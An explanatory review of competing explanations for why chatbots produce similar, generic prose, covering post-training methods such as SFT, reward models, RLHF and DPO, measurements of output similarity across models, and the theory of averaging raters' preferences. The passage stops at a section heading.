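# Competing explanations for why chatbots converge on generic prose

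## How chatbots are trained and what "generic" can mean

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer written requests in ordinary language. They come from rival companies, yet many users notice the same ideas and the same even-tempered voice in all of them. Researchers disagree about the cause. The best-known explanation is that companies train chatbots on the judgements of many people with different tastes, and that averaging those tastes produces a style nobody dislikes. Other explanations place the cause elsewhere in training, in some cases before any human judgements are collected.

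### From base model to chatbot

Every such chatbot starts out as a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to text. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each possible next token given the tokens so far, picks one, and repeats. Developers first train it only to predict the next token, using trillions of tokens from web pages, books and computer code. The result is called a base model. Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot.

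The standard training recipe came from OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. One of the paper's sample requests, "Write a story about a wise frog", is a convenient example to follow through the stages.

A base model given that request might not write a story. It continues the text, and on a web page of writing exercises the most likely continuation may be another exercise, such as one about a foolish heron. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) compares two models' responses to the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B gave the right name, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. The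 chatbot Tülu 3 405B named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) causes most of that change. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and its training set paired about 13,000 prompts with example answers for the model to imitate. Given the frog request, an annotator (a person paid to write or rate answers) writes a frog story, and training then makes each successive token of that story more probable. Afterwards the model responds to a request for a story with a story, and the kind of story depends a good deal on what the annotators wrote.

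The next step is to collect preference data. The model writes several frog stories, and a rater ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed raters between four and nine answers at a time for 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Raters can disagree. Suppose that in story A an old frog teaches tadpoles to be patient, and in story B a frog wins an argument with a heron by changing the subject. One rater may prefer A and another may prefer B. Two raters on OpenAI's team agreed about 73% of the time.

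A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any answer a score, its reward. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula of 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here P(A beats B) is the chance that a rater prefers A, r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The logistic function σ turns any number z into a probability. The chance that a rater prefers A is 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula.

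The predictions depend only on the gap between two rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every frog story changes none of them. The formula also ignores which rater made which choice. If 60 out of 100 raters choose A, the gap is about 0.4, whether all 100 were nearly indifferent or two camps had strong and opposite tastes. Ouyang and colleagues also split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted about 72% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and about 70% of those made by the group left out, so they had mostly learned something the raters shared.

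### Chasing the reward

In the last step of the classic recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes a frog story, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring stories more likely. No person reads the stories at this point. Left to itself the procedure has an obvious end. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out that the way to maximize reward alone is to give the single best-scoring answer every time, and that this remains so even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. The quantity to maximize becomes

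average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The letter π stands for the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over all possible answers to a prompt. The reference model, π_ref, is the model as it was when reinforcement learning began, usually the SFT model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average, over answers drawn from π, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is under π than under π_ref, and it is zero when the two models are identical. β sets the strength of the penalty. A larger β keeps the model closer to π_ref, and a smaller one gives it more freedom to increase its reward, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

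This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The best possible model, π*, gives an answer y a probability proportional (∝) to its probability under the reference model multiplied by e raised to the power of its reward divided by β. Let Z be the sum of this product over all answers, so that dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective then equals β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Training cannot change Z, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π* and the divergence is zero.

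If the two frog stories start out equally likely and A earns one more point of reward, the optimal model writes A about 2.7 times as often as B at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.1. Researchers in 2022 and 2023 nevertheless expected the penalty to protect variety, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) lists preventing mode collapse as one of the penalty's purposes. These ratios suggest that whether the penalty protects variety depends heavily on β and the size of the reward gaps.

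Rafailov and colleagues' main contribution was direct preference optimization (DPO), a shortcut that needs no separate reward model. Solving the last formula for the reward gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model cancels the Z terms, because both answers belong to the same prompt. The chance that A beats B then depends only on how much more the tuned model has raised A's probability, relative to the reference model, than B's. So DPO can train the chatbot directly on the preference data, pushing story A up relative to story B, without scoring any new stories. In theory, its target is the same π* as in RLHF, but *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats that equivalence as resting on an implicit assumption.

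### What has changed since 2022

The newer addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer by comparing the result of a sum with the known solution or by running the code. Lambert credits the name to the Tülu 3 project of 2024 and the method's popularity to the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. A story about a wise frog has no correct answer, so a program can check only side conditions, such as a limit of 200 words. Some developers now use rubrics to judge the qualities a program can't check. As *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains, a rubric breaks quality into explicit criteria, and a language model judges each one.

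Models have also replaced people in much of the training process. OpenAI's contractors wrote example answers by hand, but Tülu 3 was trained on about a million examples, most of them synthetic data (text written by other models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1). For 125,000 of the preference pairs used to train Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, the developers had a large model write the preferred answer and a much smaller one write the rejected answer, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs. No person chose between the answers in either set. This poses a problem for explanations that start from human raters, though the models that wrote and judged the answers may have inherited human tastes from their own training.

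### Three meanings of "generic"

Complaints about generic prose conflate three things. Within-model repetition is similarity among one model's answers to the same prompt. For example, a chatbot asked for fifty frog stories might write about a patient old frog in forty-five of them. Cross-model similarity is similarity among different models' answers, as when chatbots from several companies are asked for a metaphor about time and all call it a river. House style means words, phrases and formats that chatbots use far more often than human writers do. In *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, the essayist Gwern describes one such style, which follows a statement with its negation and then an em dash, and closes the paragraph with an antithesis.

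A chatbot can repeat itself without resembling other chatbots. For example, one company's model might nearly always write about a patient old frog, and another's about a frog who outwits a heron. A model can also have a house style without repeating its plots. It could write fifty quite different stories and end every one with "It wasn't magic. It was patience." Conversely, a model could tell the same plot fifty times in prose that no reader would take for a machine's.

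It is harder to construct a case in which two models' outputs are similar but neither model is repetitive. Suppose two chatbots use the same fifty plots, each equally often. Their collections of stories will contain the same plots, but a story picked from one will share its plot with a story picked from the other only one time in fifty. Researchers often compare such pairs by embedding similarity. They turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measure how closely the lists point the same way, usually with cosine similarity. Mathematically, over many independent draws, the average cosine similarity between two models' texts cannot exceed the average among the more repetitive model's own texts. A high average between different companies' models is therefore also evidence that at least one of the models is repetitive.

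Post-training can make wording more varied while making meaning less varied. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found this when they compared stories from post-trained Olmo 3 models with stories from the base model.

Different causes can likewise produce different kinds of generic prose. Reinforcement learning may drive a model towards one plot, but if two companies' reward models score different plots highest, each chatbot becomes more repetitive while the two become less alike. Raters who like a certain word can make it appear in all fifty plots without reducing the number of different plots. Gwern argues in *Generative AI mode collapse* that developers use ChatGPT so widely to write and rate training material that other companies' models end up imitating it. If so, that would explain why different companies' chatbots are alike,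 but not how ChatGPT itself became narrow.

### A first diagnosis and its correction

Mode collapse occurs when a model's output concentrates on a few of the many answers it could give. Korbak and colleagues list cases from translation, summarization and dialogue systems going back to 2017. *Mysteries of mode collapse* popularized the observation for general-purpose models tuned to follow instructions. Janus, a writer then at the AI safety company Conjecture, posted it on 8 November 2022.

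Janus compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a model tuned to follow instructions, with the older base model davinci. When asked whether bugs are real, the tuned model repeatedly replied that there was no one answer to the question, often assigning more than 99% probability to a single next token. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its choices fairly evenly. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random, made the output incoherent before it made it varied. Janus blamed RLHF for this behaviour, including in the post's original title.

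That was wrong, at least for text-davinci-002. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reported that the model had not gone through RLHF. OpenAI had tuned it by SFT, on human demonstrations and on model answers that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* also described davinci-002 as a supervised model and its successor, davinci-003, as a true RLHF model. RLHF may still have had an indirect effect. Asked which models had written the top-scoring answers, Jan Leike of OpenAI replied that it was a mix of previously trained ones. If some of those had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have learned their narrowness through SFT.

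A follow-up by other Conjecture researchers, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, tested text-davinci-003 on the number prompts. The strong preference for 97 was gone, and across four prompts the base model's probabilities were not consistently more spread out than those of the tuned models. Gwern objected in the comments that next-token probabilities were the wrong thing to measure, because the newer model's poems were plainly more alike than its predecessor's. He cited an over-trained OpenAI model whose stories all ended in a wedding party. Each next word in such a story can be quite uncertain even though the ending is always the same. His objection seems right, and it limits what a few random-number prompts can show in either direction. Still, the episode made supervised training a possible cause of mode collapse in its own right.

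### What each explanation predicts

There are at least eight possible explanations, and they make different predictions. The table shows what we should expect if each were the main cause.

| Explanation | Stage at which sameness should appear | Needs raters who disagree? | Should it differ between companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging of raters' tastes | RLHF or DPO | Yes | Little, if each company's raters cover a similar range of tastes |
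| Reward maximization under a KL penalty | RLHF and other reinforcement learning | No | Yes, unless the companies' rewards favour the same answers |
| Raters' liking for familiar text (typicality bias) | RLHF or DPO | No | Little, since much the same text is familiar everywhere |
| Annotators' dialect and background | SFT if they write answers, RLHF or DPO if they rate them | No | Yes, according to where each company recruits |
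| Length bias (higher scores for longer answers) | RLHF or DPO | No | Somewhat, according to how each company controls for length |
| Supervised training data | SFT | No | Yes, unless companies learn from the same data or the same teacher models |
| Habits of the base model | Before post-training | No | Little, since companies train on overlapping web text |
| Recycled model text | Base model or SFT | No | Less and less, as more model text circulates |

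Several of these explanations could be true together. Raters might mildly prefer familiar text, and reward maximization might then make the chatbot produce it almost every time. As the third column shows, only the popular explanation, averaging, requires raters to disagree. If averaging were the only cause, a chatbot tuned to one person's preferences should keep a recognizable style.

Testing the second column requires a copy of the same model from each stage of its training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released such copies in *Olmo 3*, along with the training data and variants that go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Lambert notes that the developers of the most complex commercial models have not published the full details of their training.

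## How similar chatbots' answers are

The best-known attempt to measure this similarity is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). It started with 37,426 short English requests that people had sent to GPT-4 and used GPT-4o to select the open-ended ones, meaning those with more than one good answer. This left 26,070 requests, over half of which asked for creative content. The researchers gave 100 of the open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models.

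Jiang and colleagues used fairly ordinary sampling settings, though they describe them as highly random. The temperature was 1.0, which leaves a model's probabilities unchanged, and a cut-off (top-p) removed the least likely tokens at each step, which together held roughly 10% of the probability. The results therefore show about how much variety a user would get by asking the same question again, and the models may be able to produce more.

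### What a similarity of 0.8 means

Jiang and colleagues measured embedding similarity with a model from OpenAI. If a and b are the lists of numbers for two answers, their cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out their lengths. The result is 1 if the lists point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A model's score for a request is the average result over all 1,225 pairs of its fifty answers. The score was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, where a case is one model answering one request. For comparison, two answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

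Between different models, the average cosine similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues write these figures as 71% and 82%, but they don't mean that 71% or 82% of the answers were the same.

Some of the wording did coincide, though. When asked for a short description of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OpenAI's GPT-4o both produced "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave identical answers to a request for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Because the Qwen models come from the same company, the iPhone phrases are better evidence that different companies' models write alike.

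Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, reduced the embeddings of the 1,250 answers to two dimensions and plotted them. The plot showed two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

### One river and a long tail

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 750 new time metaphors from 15 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, and obtained 2,150 of the original answers, which came from 43 open-weight models (models that anyone can download).

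The two clusters were partly an artifact of the two-dimensional plot. In the new data, two dimensions kept only 25–41% of the variation among the embeddings, depending on the topic and the embedding model. Three clustering methods applied to the full embeddings gave widely different numbers of clusters, but none gave two. Schaeffer and colleagues then had a language model, Claude Fable 5, read each answer and identify what it compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and weaving in 13.6%, versus 90.2% and 3.3% of the original answers. The rest used many rarer comparisons, including sculptors, pickpockets, glaciers and candles.

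Part of the tail came from a few models that gave several metaphors when asked for one. Among the 617 new answers that gave only one, the river's share rose to 85.1%. If anything, the correction makes the mode collapse plainer, because four in five answers use the same image instead of splitting into two clusters. However, "time" is a favourable example for showing this. Schaeffer and colleagues tried eleven other topics, including love, travel and the Internet, and "time" produced the least varied answers within single models.

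### How alike should two answers be?

Schaeffer and colleagues also object to using answers to unrelated requests, which score about 0.1 or 0.2, as the baseline. Such answers share no topic, vocabulary or format, so any writer who stays on the subject will score far higher. A better comparison is between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues identified such pairs in the original answers with a clustering algorithm and, separately, with a language model that sorted the answers by idea. The typical similarity was 0.72 with the clustering algorithm and 0.70 with the language model. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8.

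An average near 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose that 40 of a chatbot's 50 metaphors use the river and the other ten each use a different image. If pairs of river answers average 0.86 and all other pairs score 0.70, the overall average is 0.80. A chatbot that wrote 50 loose variations on the river, with every pair at 0.80, would get the same average.

Some of the effect remains under the stricter comparison. When Jiang and colleagues used min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61.2% of same-request pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. That is 1.9 times the rate for different-idea pairs by the first method and 3.1 times by the second. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the convergence is real but smaller than the original comparison suggested. Their own comparison may be somewhat too strict, because chatbots also wrote the different-idea answers, and any style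 they share raises those similarities.

The revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more careful on these points. Jiang and colleagues first wrote that the answers formed "just two primary clusters", but now write that they form "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection". They now describe the comparison with unrelated requests as a reference for the scale, "not a matched baseline for same-prompt convergence". They had also argued that the remedy had to come from training, but now count sampling methods as an important part of the solution, along with training.

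Neither team had a usable set of human answers. This matters a good deal for the river, because it is among the oldest human metaphors for time and people might well choose it often too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants, but they suspected that most of the submissions came from chatbots and left them out.

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with human answers from OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They chose 390 prompts in 13 languages, most with at least three human answers, and drew 50 answers to each from 23 open-weight models. Using the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues, they found an average similarity of 0.857 between two answers from one model, 0.750 between answers from two different models, and 0.657 between answers from two different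 people.

The fair comparison is between the last two numbers, since both compare answers by different authors. The gap of 0.093 is much smaller than the gap between 0.8 and 0.1, but it appeared in all of the 13 languages except Basque. The models also wrote about four times as much as the volunteers, which might have made their answers look more alike. When Davey and colleagues cut everything to 500 characters, the gap between one model and several people hardly changed, but they did not repeat that check for pairs of different models. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation (0.075) between similarity in length and embedding similarity across 500 pairs of chatbot answers, which is some evidence that length does not explain the gap.

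The human figure of 0.657 is also below the 0.70–0.72 that chatbots scored when their ideas differed. This suggests that chatbots' answers resemble one another in more than their main ideas, but it is weak evidence because the two studies used different prompts.

### Counting words instead

One-word answers can be compared without embeddings, because two answers either match or don't. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models from more than twenty developers 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model answered each prompt eight times. Oak made up 95% of the trees, hammer 95% of the tools, and carrot 92% of the vegetables. The most common answer made up at least 80% of the total in 28 of the 96 categories, and 58% in the median category. When the prompt was simply to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

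Oak was just as dominant when Parikh left out the one-word rule, so the rule did not create the pattern. The models also do not simply pick the most common word. "Potato" is more common in English than "carrot", but it was only 4 of the 828 vegetables the models named. The leading answer averaged 63% of the total, whereas it would have averaged 12% if the models had drawn from the same set of answers in proportion to how common each word is.

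To compare models, Parikh scored each answer by its surprisal, a measure of how unexpected it is given everyone else's answers:

s(a) = −log₂[(n(a) + 1) / (N + V)]

Here n(a) is the number of times the other models gave answer a, N is the total number of answers they gave in that category, and V is the number of different answers. The added 1 keeps the score finite for an answer no other model gave. Each extra bit means the answer is half as likely. Models' average scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional, to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. Of the 25 models that let users switch off step-by-step reasoning, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on.

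Models that don't give the most common answer tend to agree on the second most common. Of the condiments named other than ketchup, 91% were mustard. Asking for something unusual had a limited effect. Asking an earlier panel of 44 models for an unusual fruit raised the number of different fruits from 4 to 12, but 44% of the answers were durian. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar result with metaphors. When they told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid what other models would write, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

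Parikh compared the models' answers in 20 of the categories with lists that American undergraduates wrote around 2004. In 18 of those categories, the models' answers were more concentrated than the first items on the students' lists. Among trees, 31% of the students listed oak first. In the 14 categories with full human data, Parikh also gave each model a single vote, so that eight repetitions by one model could not inflate the result. The leading answer took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the students'. The tasks differed, since the students were writing long lists, and other people would have had different favourites. But a more varied population would probably spread its answers further and widen the gap.

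In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) tested whole poems rather than single words, collecting 1.13 million of them. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects, had each of 19 models write a request for every combination, and gave every request to 16 open-weight models. Varying the requests made it less likely that one prompt's wording would shape all the poems.

The word "light" appeared in more than 40% of every model's poems. Stock openings were also common. Asked for a haiku about incarceration, a model from the Allen Institute for AI began "Cold stone walls confine" and one from Meta began "Cold steel walls confine". Other habits were specific to one model family. Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26–53% of their poems, and no other model used it in more than 2%. Mistral's Ministral models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

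The models can produce far more words than they habitually use. Each rhymed at least 3,794 different words within two lines, but the most common 1% of its rhyming pairs made up between 31% and 50% of its rhymes. In 1,442 published poems by people, the figure was 12%. The comparison is rough because the human collection is much smaller and has a different mix of forms and subjects. A larger collection includes more rare rhymes, so its top 1% contains more pairs and covers more of the total. This effect alone may explain some of the difference between 12% and 31%.

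### Similar content, different manner

The poems suggest that companies' models share some habits and not others. Qiu and colleagues measured this with 25 features of 18 models' answers, from meaning and grammar to the use of headings. For each feature they calculated

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

where D_inter is the average distance between two models' answers to the same prompt, D_intra is the distance between two answers from one model, and D_random is the distance between answers picked at random from all prompts and models. N is 1 if different models are as alike as one model is to itself, and 0 if they are no more alike than random answers.

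N was highest for embedding similarity, at 0.905. It was 0.341 for overlap in exact phrases, so the shared iPhone phrases were probably not typical. It was lowest for how answers open (0.115) and close (0.101). Two chatbots will often make the same points, but each has its own way of greeting the user and signing off. Some of what readers call the chatbot voice is therefore specific to one company's chatbots.

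Qiu and colleagues also had people judge 90 pairs of answers. The judges' ratings of likeness in meaning correlated more strongly with a method that matches answers sentence by sentence (0.606) than with embedding similarity (0.417). Between 2024 and 2026, in five families of open-weight models, the embedding distance between different models fell by 10.0%, but the sentence-level distance rose by 9.6%. If the judges' ratings are a good guide, the sentence-level figure deserves more trust, and the common impression that all chatbots are becoming the same is at least partly wrong. Repetition within each model did grow on most features.

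### Do readers just see too much of it?

One view attributes much of the problem to how much chatbot prose people read. Many people now read thousands of pages from a chatbot in a year, on subjects from tax to bereavement, and few have ever read that much by one author. Any author's habits would become irritating after that much reading. A blogger at slhck.info (2026), complaining of "Claudish", picks out Claude's phrases "the single most important correction" and "it does not survive contact with the source data". Either would go unnoticed in a colleague's memo. The haiku about cold stone walls is also unremarkable unless one has read the other haiku.

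This view is a serious objection to some of the numbers above. The 0.857 figure comes from one model, while the 0.657 figure comes from several people. Nobody has the matching figure for one person, because a person asked the same question fifty times would remember the earlier answers. Without that memory, a single writer, such as a newspaper columnist, might also score rather high. Davey and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that most people hear from many humans but consult the same model. That argument is close to the overexposure view itself.

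But overexposure cannot account for results that measure the text itself rather than a reader's reaction to it. Two different models were more alike than two different people, and 105 models with one vote each agreed far more than the students did. Overexposure is better suited to explaining why house style grates, particularly the mannerisms of the chatbot a person uses most. A direct test would be to give the same prose to heavy users and to people who hardly ever use a chatbot. If only the heavy users found it generic, repetition would explain much of the complaint.

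### What remains to be explained

Any explanation of the sameness has to account for both the similarities and the differences between models. Rival companies' models choose the same tree and the same metaphor, and often the same second choice, but they begin and end answers differently, and one family uses the word "plea" especially often. An explanation also has to cover why the models seldom produce rarer rhymes and images even though they can.

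The degree of agreement may be the hardest part to explain. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of the American students, but it made up only 3 of the models' 828 answers. Averaging people's tastes might well put apple first, but orange would still appear more often than it did. Something else has to turn a common preference into a nearly unanimous one.

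## Averaging the tastes of raters who disagree

A reward model pools the choices of all its raters. A style that some raters love and others hate loses more comparisons than a style that nobody strongly dislikes. On this view, training pushes a chatbot towards the answer that the fewest people dislike, and rival companies' chatbots end up with the same voice because their raters have a similar range of tastes.

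*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions averaging as a reported cause of sameness in creative writing, because it may have reduced a wide range of preferences to a narrow one. *Why AI writing is mid*, an essay in the language-model newsletter Interconnects, says that "aggregate preferences suppress quirks". It adds that style has to compete with clarity, honesty and other goals in the same training.

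### A style that is everyone's second choice

Suppose the readers of frog stories fall into three equal groups. One likes comic stories best, another lyrical stories and the third eerie stories. Each group ranks a plain, gentle story second and the other two styles tied for last.

When a plain story meets a comic one, the comic group chooses the comic story and the other two groups choose the plain one, so plain wins two to one. It beats the lyrical and eerie stories by the same margin. When comic meets lyrical, the two groups of admirers cancel out and the eerie group splits evenly, which makes a tie. Each style's average win rate against the other three is therefore

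plain: (2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3) / 3 = 2/3

comic, lyrical or eerie: (1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2) / 3 = 4/9

The plain story receives the highest reward although it is nobody's favourite. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a two-to-one win rate corresponds to a modest reward lead of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the four styles start out equally likely, the optimal model at β = 1 writes the plain story 40% of the time instead of 25%. For the model to write it almost every time, training would also have to enlarge the lead.

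The result depends on what people rank second. Suppose instead that the comic group's second choice is lyrical, the lyrical group's is eerie and the eerie group's is comic, and that every group ranks plain third. Two of the three groups now prefer each distinctive style to the plain one, so the plain story's reward is 0.69 lower than the others'. Averaging produces bland prose only if blandness is a common second choice, which isn't obvious, since someone who loves comic fiction may well find good lyrical prose less dull than plain prose.

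### What a comparison leaves out

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what ordinary preference learning does when something the reward model can't see, such as the rater's identity, affects the choices. They define the Borda count of an option a, out of n options, as

BC(a) = (1/n) · Σ_b P(a beats b)

which is its average chance of winning a comparison. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival a voter ranks lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted rewards put the options in exactly the same order as their Borda counts. The proof assumes that raters compare pairs drawn uniformly at random, that there is no limit to the data, and that the reward model can assign any score to any option.

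The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that a Borda count can fail to select an option that beats every other one head to head. This can happen with the first set of frog-story rankings if 55% of readers love comic stories best and the rest split equally between lyrical and eerie. Comic then beats each of the other styles, including plain, but its average win rate is only 62.5%, against 66.7% for plain, so plain gets the higher reward. Comic gets the higher reward only when more than 60% of readers love comic stories best.

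The comparisons also don't record how strongly anyone feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count equals

BC(a) = average over raters z of F_z(u_z(a))

Here u_z(a) is how much rater z values option a, and F_z turns that value into a percentile among all the options. The formula averages percentiles, so a rater who adores a story and a rater who slightly prefers it can count the same.

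Suppose every reader in the example gets 10 units of enjoyment from a favourite style, 3 from plain and 2 from each of the others. Average enjoyment is then 4.7 for each distinctive style and 3 for plain. If a favourite were worth only 4 units, the averages would be 2.7 and 3. Readers would make the same choices in both cases, so no method that learns only from choices can determine which average is higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this. "Averaging tastes" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the explanation. If readers liked their favourites enough, averaging their actual enjoyment would favour the distinctive styles, but the plain story wins because comparisons don't record how strongly readers feel.

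Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which spares most users a small annoyance but seriously harms the students who need the money. But the researchers warn that a system that gave full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

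Even when raters disagree, preference learning generally ranks options by average enjoyment if raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. Random mistakes by careless raters might meet these conditions. Tastes in frog stories don't, because readers disagree a great deal about the comic story and not at all about the plain one.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also cites a reply by Dai and Fleisig (2024), who argue that elections are an imperfect model for RLHF. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a chatbot can give an enormous number of answers, and raters can't choose a lyrical frog story if the model never writes one. The chatbot also changes while the company is still collecting raters' choices.

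### One reward for several groups

If raters belong to distinct groups, a single reward model learns a blend of their choices. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues write this blend in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) as p = Σ η_u · p_u, where η_u is group u's share of the raters and p_u is the probability that a member of the group prefers the first answer. When a plain answer is compared with a comic one, the blend is 2/3, which matches none of the groups because one never chooses plain and the other two always do.

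Chakraborty and colleagues then prove what they call an impossibility result. They start with the distance between the parameters of the shared reward model, φ*, and those of a reward model for group u alone, φ_u:

‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε · (1 − η_u) / (4D)

The term ε measures how far the group's preferences differ from everyone else's, and D limits the size of the numerical features from which the model computes a reward. If the group is distinctive and has to share the model with others, the distance can't be zero, and its minimum grows as the group's share shrinks. A second theorem extends this result to the chatbot, which must fall short of the best possible chatbot for that group by some minimum amount. That minimum rises as the KL penalty weakens.

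Chakraborty and colleagues illustrated the problem by training GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on film reviews. In their artificial preference data, 80% of the raters liked positive reviews and 20% liked short ones. The tuned model wrote positive reviews but did not favor short ones. In a second experiment, GPT-4 simulated raters from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model correctly predicted 70.4% of the first group's choices and 66.8% of the second's. When the second group was ten times larger, accuracy fell to 42% for the first group, worse than guessing, and rose to 71.6% for the second.

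These experiments support only part of the averaging explanation. A single reward did erase the minority's taste, but it favored the majority's taste rather than a compromise that both groups found tolerable. *PAFO* (2026) describes the same tendency in reward models trained on mixed data. If most raters preferred comic stories by a wide enough margin, a pooled reward would produce a chatbot that was always joking, which would be repetitive but not bland.

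### How much raters disagree

Most preference datasets have too few ratings per answer to measure disagreement. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 ratings from 2,296 people on answers to 50 of the open-ended requests from their study of how similar chatbots are. Twenty-five people scored each of 750 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of 500 pairs of answers. The raters often disagreed, and for some pairs they split almost evenly across all five options, which ranged from one answer being much better to the other being much better.

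Reward models were mediocre at predicting the average rating. Across all 750 answers, the scores from six leading reward models had an average correlation of 0.33 with the average human rating, and individual models ranged from 0.08 to 0.46. Language models that Jiang and colleagues prompted to act as judges averaged 0.31. Among the 60 answers whose ratings were most evenly spread, the correlation fell to 0.18 for the reward models and 0.28 for the judges.

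Jiang and colleagues conclude that these systems track people less well where tastes diverge, but the evidence is mixed. When they selected the 60 most disputed answers by the share of raters outside the majority, the reward models' correlation was 0.32, almost the same as for the full set. The fall under the first method may also be partly statistical. If an answer's ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5, their average is close to 3, and a correlation is hard to find among answers with nearly equal averages.

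Chung and colleagues had 60 readers each judge 100 pairs of literary passages, which were about 150 words long and mostly by human authors. The readers agreed only minimally. Some of this disagreement may be carelessness, but much of it probably reflects stable personal taste, because random slips can't be predicted and many of the readers' choices could be. A small model trained on 90 of one reader's choices predicted that reader's other choices with 75.8% accuracy, and 15 choices were enough for about 70%.

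A model trained on the readers' majority votes predicted those votes with 67.7% accuracy. The two models were predicting different things, so the eight-point gap between them is not a reliable measure of the accuracy lost by averaging. The 60 readers' choices also average only three per pair, and a majority of three is an unreliable measure of collective taste.

Readers' tastes may also fall into groups. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) trained a separate model of each reader's judgements of fiction, then grouped the readers by which features of the text mattered to them. The method had no information about the readers' backgrounds, yet general readers fell mostly into one of the two resulting clusters, while literature students were spread across both. If a company hires mostly general readers as raters, a pooled reward will tend to follow the tastes of their cluster.

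The averaging explanation requires raters to disagree, and they do, at least about fiction. They may disagree less about ordinary requests, on which OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT mostly agreed.

### Does variety return when tastes are kept apart?

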